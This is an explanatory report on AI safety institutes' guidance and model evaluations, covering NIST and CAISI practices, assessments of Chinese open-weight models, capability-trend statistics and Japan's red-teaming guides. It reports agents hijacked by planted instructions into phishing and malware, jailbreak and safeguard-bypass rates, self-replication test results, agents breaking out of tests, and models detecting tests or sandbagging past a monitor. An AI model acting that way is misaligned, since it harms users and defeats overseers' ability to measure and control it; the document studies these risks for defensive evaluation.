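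Parnes's main objection in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026) is that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. This is partly fair. The agencies advise operators to set up a channel for outsiders' reports and to coordinate with the people affected, but they give little guidance to somebody whose software project an agent attacks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the report of its May workshop, listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as a subject for further work (NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where it used to write "AI").

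The newest draft, SP 2400-801, is about measuring uplift. CAISI announced it on 24 November 2026 in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and comments are open until 22 February 2027. Common rules would help researchers. UK AISI reported an odds ratio for its protocol-writing study, RAND reported percentage points for its cyber trial, and trials differ in how long participants work and what help the control group gets. Those differences make it hard to tell whether two studies have conflicting findings about AI or only measured different things.

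### Whether anyone follows the guidance

All of these documents are voluntary, and there is little direct evidence of how far they have changed what AI companies do. Companies publish system cards, hire outsiders to attack their safeguards and pay people who find flaws, all of which AI 800-1 recommends. But leading companies did many of these things before the first draft, and in the second draft CAISI suggested that companies align their reports with commitments they had already made. CAISI may mostly have written down existing good practice. That could still help smaller developers, who would otherwise have to work it out for themselves.

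UK AISI's reforms after the July incident show the same difficulty. They closely resemble what the American agencies recommend, but the institute announced them about two weeks before the agencies published their practices, so the published guidance can't have been the cause. The institute and the agencies may have drawn the same lessons from similar failures.

NIST published a report, GCR 26-069, that outlines a way to test whether an AI standard achieves its goals. GovCIO Media's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards* described the report's "theory of change" approach and reported that AI standards often lack clear metrics. A theory of change lists the steps through which a document is supposed to have an effect, so that researchers can check each one. For the incident practices, they could count how many developers adopted the rules on internet access, then check whether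 those developers' agents broke out of tests less often and whether fewer outsiders were harmed. Counting downloads or public endorsements would cover only the earliest steps.

Voluntary guidance can also become a requirement through another organisation's rules. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, to support evaluations of AI at the procurement stage. If the government made good testing a condition of its contracts, companies would have to comply to win them. The agencies also linked the incident practices to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, so a company that already organises its security around that framework can add the practices to its existing checklists.

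### Whether the process is fast enough

The comment period for the uplift draft lasts 90 days. By UK AISI's measurements, the length of cyber tasks that models can reliably complete has doubled every five months since late 2024. At that pace, it would grow by about half before the comment period ends. NIST then has to read the comments and revise the draft. Its report on the May 2026 workshop took more than five months to appear, and AI 800-1 is still unfinished more than two years after its first draft.

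NIST can move faster. NIST and the two security agencies published the incident practices as version 1.0, instead of as a draft for comment, less than three months after UK AISI's July incident. They kept the advice fairly general and said they expected new technical solutions to change the details. Skipping the comment period probably saved months, but it also gave fewer people outside government a chance to spot gaps such as the one Parnes described.

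Speed matters much less for some documents than for others. Keller and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of accuracy applies to any model and will be as useful in five years as it is now. Advice on which tests to run goes out of date much sooner, as UK AISI found when two new models beat its hardest cyber range. The size threshold in AI 800-1 may also become outdated, since the document covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters. If developers learn to build dangerous capabilities into smaller models, those models will fall outside the guidance until NIST revises it.

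## US government assessments of Chinese models

CAISI writes its guidance for anyone who tests AI, but every model assessment it has published since the o1 report of December 2024 has been of a Chinese model. One reason is that President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 tells the centre to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. CAISI says it must also assess how American and "adversary" systems compare, how widely people use foreign AI, and whether adversaries' systems have security flaws or spread malign foreign influence.

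The other reason is that China's leading developers usually release their models' weights, so CAISI can test the models and publish the results without anyone's consent, whereas it tests unreleased American models under agreements with their developers.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first such report, on the Chinese company DeepSeek, on 30 September 2025. DeepSeek's R1 model had attracted worldwide attention that January. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, the only open-weight American model in the comparison. The testers used 19 benchmarks, a mix of public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

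The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The table gives some of the scores that CAISI published that December, when it added Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| Benchmark (% of tasks solved) | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
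|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |

DeepSeek was clearly behind in cybersecurity. In the other subjects, the result depends on the American model used for comparison. V3.1 scored slightly higher than Opus 4 in science and four points higher in mathematics, and it beat gpt-oss by 12 points on the software test. A programmer who wanted an open-weight model that autumn could reasonably have chosen V3.1 based on these scores.

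CAISI found that an American model performed about as well as DeepSeek V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the model as GPT-5-mini. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* noted that CAISI chose a smaller model to match V3.1's performance and acknowledged the limits of comparing their costs directly. The comparison is reasonable for somebody paying for each task, but a company that runs DeepSeek on its own machines has different costs.

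Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow planted instructions that hijacked them. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. R1-0528 also answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The jailbreak result is easier to interpret because it gives both rates, whereas "12 times as likely" could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%.

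CAISI tested the downloaded weights, not DeepSeek's hosted service, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* pointed out. A company can add filters around a model it hosts, so these figures apply best to people who run DeepSeek themselves.

To measure censorship, the testers asked politically sensitive questions and counted how often the answers echoed inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American models. CAISI said the security flaws and censorship might pose a risk to app developers, consumers and national security. It also reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

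### Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.2

In the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, the censorship results varied widely by language. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, about the same as R1-0528. It agreed with 7% in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI warned readers not to compare these scores with those in the DeepSeek report, because it had since expanded the set of questions.

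CAISI considered Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Its software score fits that description, but in cyber it gained nearly 14 points on one benchmark and nothing on the other. Few people were using the model, which had a tenth as many downloads as R1 a month after release.

By summer 2026 the gap had narrowed. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

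CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the 31 public hijacking attacks worked on the model, and that it refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a jailbreak. But it never refused requests to build exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) when testers didn't state a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

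### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American institutes published a joint preliminary assessment that covered only hacking. They concluded that K3 was significantly weaker than the latest frontier models but stronger than GLM-5.2 (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026).

Their main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 flaws found since 2023 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 achievements per flaw, from reproducing a crash to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

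Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 24.4% and the leading American models 76.2% on average, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Most of the achievements counted in these scores are intermediate steps, so K3's score doesn't mean it broke into a third of the targets. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. If K3 could do this one time in ten, it would have had about a 1% chance of failing all 41 tasks, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

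K3 did better on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that UK AISI also used to test Mythos Preview. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. Its result is close to the 16 steps that UK AISI reported in April for Opus 4.6, which was released in February. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can do so but leaves its success rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45%. As before, nobody was defending the network.

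### Disabled safeguards and limited hosting

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as filters that block hacking requests, so that refusals would not lower the scores. The 76.2% therefore measures what the American models can do without those safeguards, and ordinary customers would have to defeat the filters to get that performance.

K3's safeguards, by contrast, did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking the simulated network. For a criminal without a working jailbreak, K3 might have been more useful than a stronger American model that refused to help. The institutes' comparison is the right one for judging how far behind Chinese developers are, but it exaggerates the difference in how useful the models are to a criminal.

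The institutes also ran only a selection of cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not describe. They probably used somebody else's servers, since the weights were not yet due for release. They based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, which tests browser exploits, while their estimates for other models covered more tasks and more kinds of hacking. They gave K3 a wider margin of error for this reason, but the estimate still doesn't measure its ability in cryptography or website security.

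The Decoder suggested that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, might explain why K3 did worse at hacking than on general tests. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on its models' answers would learn little about hacking. The scores also fit the simpler possibility that Moonshot AI put little effort into training K3 to hack.

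### GLM-5.3

Three weeks after the K3 assessment, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model much better at hacking than K3. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

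Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, lists an ExploitBench score of 54.4%. CAISI measured about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61%, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, whereas Japan's AI safety institute allowed one attempt and measured 52%.

| Model | Who reported the score | ExploitBench score |
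|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, 8 July 2026 | 21.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026 | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026 | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 54.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, best of three attempts | about 61% |
| Leading American models, average | UK AISI and CAISI, 23 July 2026 | 76.2% |

Z.ai had more than doubled its score in about two months, even by the lower estimates, so K3's failure to achieve full exploits was a poor guide to what open-weight models would be able to do by the end of the summer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written outside government, also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, using an index from the research group Epoch AI. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 found a slightly longer lag, with Chinese models generally trailing American ones by roughly eight months.

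Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and benefits from this comparison. But the result is not surprising, because CAISI and UK AISI had already found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 allowed exploit development.

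### What the Commerce Secretary said

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as a national victory. In a statement in CAISI's announcement, he said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

The cyber and security results support part of Lutnick's statement. But on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89.0% and the best American model 90.2%. CAISI also worded its conclusion more carefully than Lutnick did, writing that DeepSeek's flaws "may pose a risk". It tested only three models, all from one Chinese company, so it had no evidence about foreign AI in general, which includes French and British products.

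The later reports are more restrained. CAISI's announcements for Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no statement from a minister. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI qualified its main rankings with "probably" and warned that testing the Chinese companies' own services might produce different results, especially for security and safeguards. A reader who knows the work only through Lutnick's statement would miss most of these qualifications.

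### The charge of national bias

The US government's assessments are open to the charge of national bias. The Commerce Department promotes American AI, and its testers publish critical reports only on models from China, the main foreign competitor. Some of the test settings also favour American models. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters for the capability tests, which raised their scores, and switched them on for the safeguard tests, which made them look safer. The Chinese models had no such filters in either set of tests.

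Each choice is defensible on its own, because capability tests should measure skill and safeguard tests should reflect what users will get. OpenAI's customers get an outer filter that somebody who downloads GLM-5.2 doesn't. The censorship tests are more one-sided, because CAISI checked only for the Chinese government's narratives. This is a sensible way to look for Chinese influence, but it can't show which model is more neutral overall.

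CAISI publishes its methods and margins of error, which is its best defence against accusations of bias. For GLM-5.2, it listed its hardware, computing budgets and software settings, and reproduced two of Z.ai's own results to check that the model was running properly. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, which suggests it was not trying to make the model look bad, since the scores would have been 5–10% lower without the prompt.

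Others have reached similar results. AISI found in its own tests that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, which is consistent with CAISI's comparison to Opus 4.6. On its page for GLM-5.3, Z.ai lists the same ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as the joint assessment, to the decimal. Z.ai is unlikely to have published an unfairly low score for its own earlier model.

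Published error bars are less useful for answering the charge, because they cover chance and not the testers' choices. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, the joint assessment reported a score three points higher. That difference is more than three standard errors, so something in the set-up had probably changed. It is too small to affect the ranking, since Mythos Preview had scored 57.2%.

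Outsiders also can't rerun the private tests, some of which had the largest gaps between models. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished software test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, they scored 75.3% and 89.6%. The gap may be smaller on the public test because some of its questions were in GLM-5.2's training data, or because PortBench is harder and separates strong models better.

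CAISI's measurements look sound, but its choice of models is harder to defend. It needs a company's cooperation to test an unreleased American model, but not to test gpt-oss, an American model that anyone can download. CAISI has used gpt-oss as a comparison in reports on Chinese models but has never published a report on gpt-oss's weaknesses. An instruction to evaluate Chinese models can explain that omission.

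## Combining many tests into capability trends

An assessment of one model, such as CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, measures that model's ability at the time of the test. A minister deciding how much to spend on cyber defence also needs to know how fast models are improving. To measure that, an institute has to put results from many models on one scale.

### Why institutes pool their results

Suppose the best current model solves half of a set of hacking tasks. The government probably has time to prepare if the best model a year earlier solved 45%, but it has very little if that earlier model solved 10%.

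Pooling also lets an institute publish results it would otherwise keep private. By late 2025 UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models but had shared its findings mainly within government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some tests used unreleased versions, or versions with different safeguards from the public product. A chart of unlabelled points can include such results without revealing how a particular company's model did. AISI says the report is meant to illustrate trends, not to compare models or developers, and doesn't give confidentiality as its reason for leaving out the names.

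Because the report doesn't name the systems, a hospital choosing a chatbot can't tell which ones resisted jailbreaks for hours and which gave way to basic ones. Outsiders also can't compare a result with the developer's own figures or see whether one company made most of the progress. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 likewise gave an average of 76.2% for American models without naming them (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*), and that average could hide one model far ahead of the rest.

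The missing names also make errors in the trend harder to correct. UK AISI plotted each model at its original release date, but for some models released before 2025 it had tested a later, presumably better version. Those early points are too high for their dates, so the trend line rises too slowly. The institute acknowledges this, but nobody outside it can correct the trend without knowing which points are affected.

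### What the Trends Report found

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. Most of its charts show the best result so far at each date, so the plotted lines cannot fall, even if a company's next model is worse at the task.

In biology and chemistry, the institute compared models with people with PhDs or equivalent experience, using two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first passed the biology baseline in early 2024, and the best model later scored about 61%, a relative improvement of 60% over the experts. On questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored about 83%, a relative improvement of almost 90%.

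By mid-2025, models could also outperform experts on questions that included photographs of laboratory work. They were weaker at designing plasmids, the rings of DNA that genetic engineers use. They could find the right DNA sequences online from general instructions, but struggled to put them together in the correct order.

To measure autonomy, the report used 11 of the 20 groups of self-replication tasks in RepliBench. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running.

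UK AISI also used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 records of past tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test. AISI found no written statement by a model that it intended to sandbag, though a few models detected the test and behaved differently. The monitor would have missed a model that left this intention out of its written reasoning. In December 2026, AISI reported that AI systems were becoming harder to oversee.

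The report's hacking figures have become outdated the fastest. The best models of 2025 solved apprentice-level tasks half the time. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 solved 99% of tasks at the next level up, practitioner, in spring 2026.

| Measure | Trends Report, December 2025 | Newer result |
|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | About 50% at apprentice level | 99% at practitioner level (GPT-5.5) |
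| Expert-level cyber tasks | First successes in 2025 | 71.4% (GPT-5.5) |
| Simulated networks | Low success on the second and third of nine stages | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra finished the hardest range in every completed run |
| Doubling time for cyber tasks | About 8 months | 4.7 months |
| Lag of open models | 4–8 months on general tests | 4–7 months on cyber tests |

The safeguards result, a 40-fold rise in expert effort, is harder to update because UK AISI's later test of GPT-5.5 covered hacking, not biology. The biology and chemistry scores are also for models more than a year old.

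### Working out a doubling time

UK AISI measures progress in hacking by how fast the time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) grows. If the horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In the Trends Report, the institute estimated an upper bound of roughly eight months for *d*. By February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. The table applies both figures to the 16-minute horizon that AISI estimated for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 80% success.

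| Months later | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 6 | 27 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 12 | 45 minutes | 94 minutes |
| 24 | 2.1 hours | 9.2 hours |

At the faster rate, the horizon is about twice as long as at the slower rate after one year, and more than four times as long after two. A government that planned its defences around the 2025 estimate would be badly behind by then.

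Testers can turn the formula round to find *d* from two measurements:

*d* = *t* / log₂(*H*₂ / *H*₁)

If a time horizon rose from 10 minutes to 60 over 28 months, it would double 2.58 times, or about once every 11 months. UK AISI's horizon at 50% success rose from below 10 minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, so it grew more than sixfold and its doubling time was shorter. The institute fits a curve to the best models' results at each date instead of relying on two points.

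The 4.7-month doubling time doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving out one at a time only moved the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. At those rates, the 16-minute horizon would grow to between 84 and 122 minutes after a year. UK AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests on software tasks. The starting date probably matters more than which models are included, since the eight-month estimate included the slower progress of 2023 and early 2024.

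A change in test methods can also look like progress in the models. In one experiment, two weeks' work on the scaffold raised a model's success rate on practice cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens needed before. If an institute improved its scaffold every year and plotted the results on one line, it would record faster progress than the models had made. UK AISI therefore has a good reason to keep using its simple scaffold and low token cap when it measures the trend.

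The trend has also failed at least once to predict near-term progress. At 4.7 months per doubling, horizons would take about 26 months to grow from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the institute's set. The frontier was somewhat closer than that, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best hacking model of its time. But Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt only about half a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out. UK AISI says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and in May it could not tell whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

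### Estimating ability from many benchmarks

A time horizon only works if somebody has timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take. CAISI instead estimates difficulty from the models' own results, using an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In a common version, the chance that a model solves a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

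Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply that chance changes around that point. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if *a* is 1 and 88% if *a* is 2. A model one unit below succeeds 27% or 12% of the time, respectively. The higher *a* is, the better the task separates slightly stronger models from slightly weaker ones.

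Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability. Models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as their tests overlap enough. This is useful for a history covering several years, because a plain average would favour a model that happened to take easy tests.

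For its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It set *a* to 1 for every task, because this version is simple and predicts results well. It then converted abilities to a points scale, like chess ratings, on which 200 more points triple a model's odds of solving a task. The next table shows each model's chance on three invented tasks, calculated from CAISI's scores.

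| Model | CAISI's score | Task of difficulty 800 | Task of difficulty 1,000 | Task of difficulty 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,260 | 93% | 81% | 58% |
| Opus 4.6 | 999 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 | 43% | 20% | 8% |

CAISI plotted the scores against release dates and fitted one line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones. V4 Pro's lag is the number of months between the date when the American line reached its score and its own release. CAISI estimated the lag at about eight months, which matches its finding that V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, released the previous August.

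GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as V4 Pro and scored 460 points higher. If GPT-5.5 was on the trend line for American models, a lag of eight months means that the line was rising by about 57 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, equals about half a month. Chance therefore has little effect on the estimated lag, and most of the disagreement is about which tests CAISI used.

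### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's own results suggested a much shorter lag. According to CAISI, they put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months older. Most of the difference comes from three of CAISI's nine benchmarks: CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges; PortBench, the unpublished software test that CAISI also used for GLM-5.2; and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles.

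| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Average of the other six | 87.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

On the other six tests, which cover science, mathematics and software, V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on average. A lag based on those alone would be closer to DeepSeek's two months than to CAISI's eight.

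CAISI's weighting increases the influence of the three harder tests. CAISI gave each of five subjects the same weight, and two of those subjects, hacking and abstract reasoning, had only one test each among the nine. If the same rule applied to those nine tests alone, the three harder tests would have half the total weight. The hacking score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 challenges and used its statistical model to fill in the rest.

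Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, and CAISI had not yet described it in detail when it published the evaluation, so readers have to trust that the tasks are fair and that nothing in the set-up held DeepSeek back. Public tests avoid this problem, but developers may have trained on them. The mathematics tests were also too easy to separate these models, all of which scored at least 90%. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's published score on a science test.

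UK AISI's tests support CAISI's results on hacking. In July 2026, AISI found that V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on short cyber tasks and worse than Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. Both results put it below Opus 4.6. AISI's tests are also private, but AISI belongs to a different government and was comparing open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones.

More seriously, the eight-month figure reduces several abilities to one number. CAISI's statistical model assumes that an AI model with a higher score is more likely to succeed at every task. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points more than V4 Pro, yet V4 Pro beat it on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. A company that wanted help with mathematics could reasonably treat V4 Pro as almost current, while PortBench matters more to one that wanted an agent for long software jobs.

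### The cost comparison

CAISI also compared the cost of using V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model left after it excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher.

How much cheaper V4 Pro looks depends heavily on the model it is compared with. When UK AISI compared it with Opus 4.5, its closest match on short cyber tasks, tasks that both models always solved cost an average of $0.28 with V4 Pro and $12.50 with Opus 4.5, about 45 times as much. UK AISI used different tasks and prices from two months later, but most of the difference from CAISI's result must come from comparing V4 Pro with an expensive model instead of a cheap one. CAISI's comparison suits a buyer looking for the best cheap model, but it doesn't show how much a company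 now using Opus would save by switching.

CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so its cost figures leave out money spent on failed attempts. If a model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, each solved task costs $2 on average, but this method would record $1. CAISI also dropped its two held-out tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, from the cost comparison for technical reasons, so the cost figures come entirely from tests that developers could have prepared for.

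Even so, the result is some evidence against the accusation that CAISI always favours American products. CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek found that the American model cost 35% less on average. In 2026 CAISI reported that the Chinese model was usually cheaper, and made this one of its main findings.

### Why estimates of the open-weight gap differ

CAISI's eight months and UK AISI's four to seven need not conflict, because they measure different things. CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones in five subjects, while UK AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, and only in hacking. UK AISI's four-month figure is for GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, after V4 Pro.

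UK AISI estimated V4 Pro's own lag at five months on short tasks. It gave no exact lag on The Last Ones, but V4 Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the closed frontier. So the British result on long attacks is at least as unfavourable to DeepSeek as the American one.

The Trends Report had found a similar split in outside data. Open models trailed by four months on a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis, and by up to eight months on METR's tests of longer tasks. UK AISI suggested that developers behind the frontier might be training harder for well-known benchmarks, or that open models might be worse at long tasks. In *Import AI 465*, Clark took the larger gap on UK AISI's simulated networks as a sign that open models generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with the developers of open models, but the pattern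 also appears in estimates from people who don't sell models.

Researchers at Epoch AI produced two of those estimates. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used a general index that combines many tests and found a gap half the size of CAISI's in the same month. Barry later found a longer gap for hacking, which *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in October. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent figure, based on a different general index, from Artificial Analysis.

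| Source | Date | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | Five subjects, some held-out tests | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index | About 3 months |

The general indexes give estimates of three or four months, while tests of hacking and tests that use unpublished questions mostly give longer ones. A security official should use the hacking estimates and plan for the lower end, because preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late.

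The lag also depends on the date of the calculation. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer model from Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had been the first closed model to reach the same score. By 3 December no open model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. It will keep growing by a day each day until a stronger open model appears.

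Raschka started from each open model and looked back for the first closed model with the same score. In the Trends Report, UK AISI started from closed models and looked forward for the first open model to catch up. With UK AISI's method, a closed model that no open model has matched doesn't have a lag yet, so an average of the completed cases would leave out the slowest ones and make the lag look too short. UK AISI marked the unmatched models separately on its chart, which at least lets readers see how many there are.

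In July, UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, gave a partial answer. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither finished the institute's hardest one. Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights about five months after the release of Mythos 5, and UK AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held. Defenders had about as much warning as before, but anyone could now download a model that was much better at hacking.

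## What Japan, Singapore, Korea, Canada and France have produced

Smaller institutes can test open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro without asking the developer, so they can do some frontier testing without special access to American companies. Japan began publishing tests of this kind in October 2026, after spending more than two years mostly writing guides. The institutes in Singapore, Korea, Canada and France do quite different work, partly because their governments put them in very different kinds of organisation.

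### Japan

The Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency. It has about 30 staff, some of them part-time, and its director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurance group Sompo. Twelve ministries and agencies help set its direction, and five public research bodies work with it under partnership agreements. The institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes it as a virtual organisation and acknowledges that its many layers of governance, and its partners' different rules on handling information, make it hard to respond quickly.

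The first main products of Japan's institute were two guides for companies. One lists what to check in an AI system, such as fairness, privacy and security. The other explains red teaming, which means attacking one's own system as an outsider would. In March 2025 the institute added a worked example to the red-teaming guide, in which testers attack a system that searches outside documents and uses them in its answers. They list the harms they fear, plan attacks that could cause them, carry out the attacks and report the results. The guide includes the paperwork from each stage, so a company can copy the whole procedure. The example covers only text, so a company whose product handles images or speech has to work out those attacks for itself.

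In September 2025 the institute released an open-source tool that turns the guides into test questions and runs them. About ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements.

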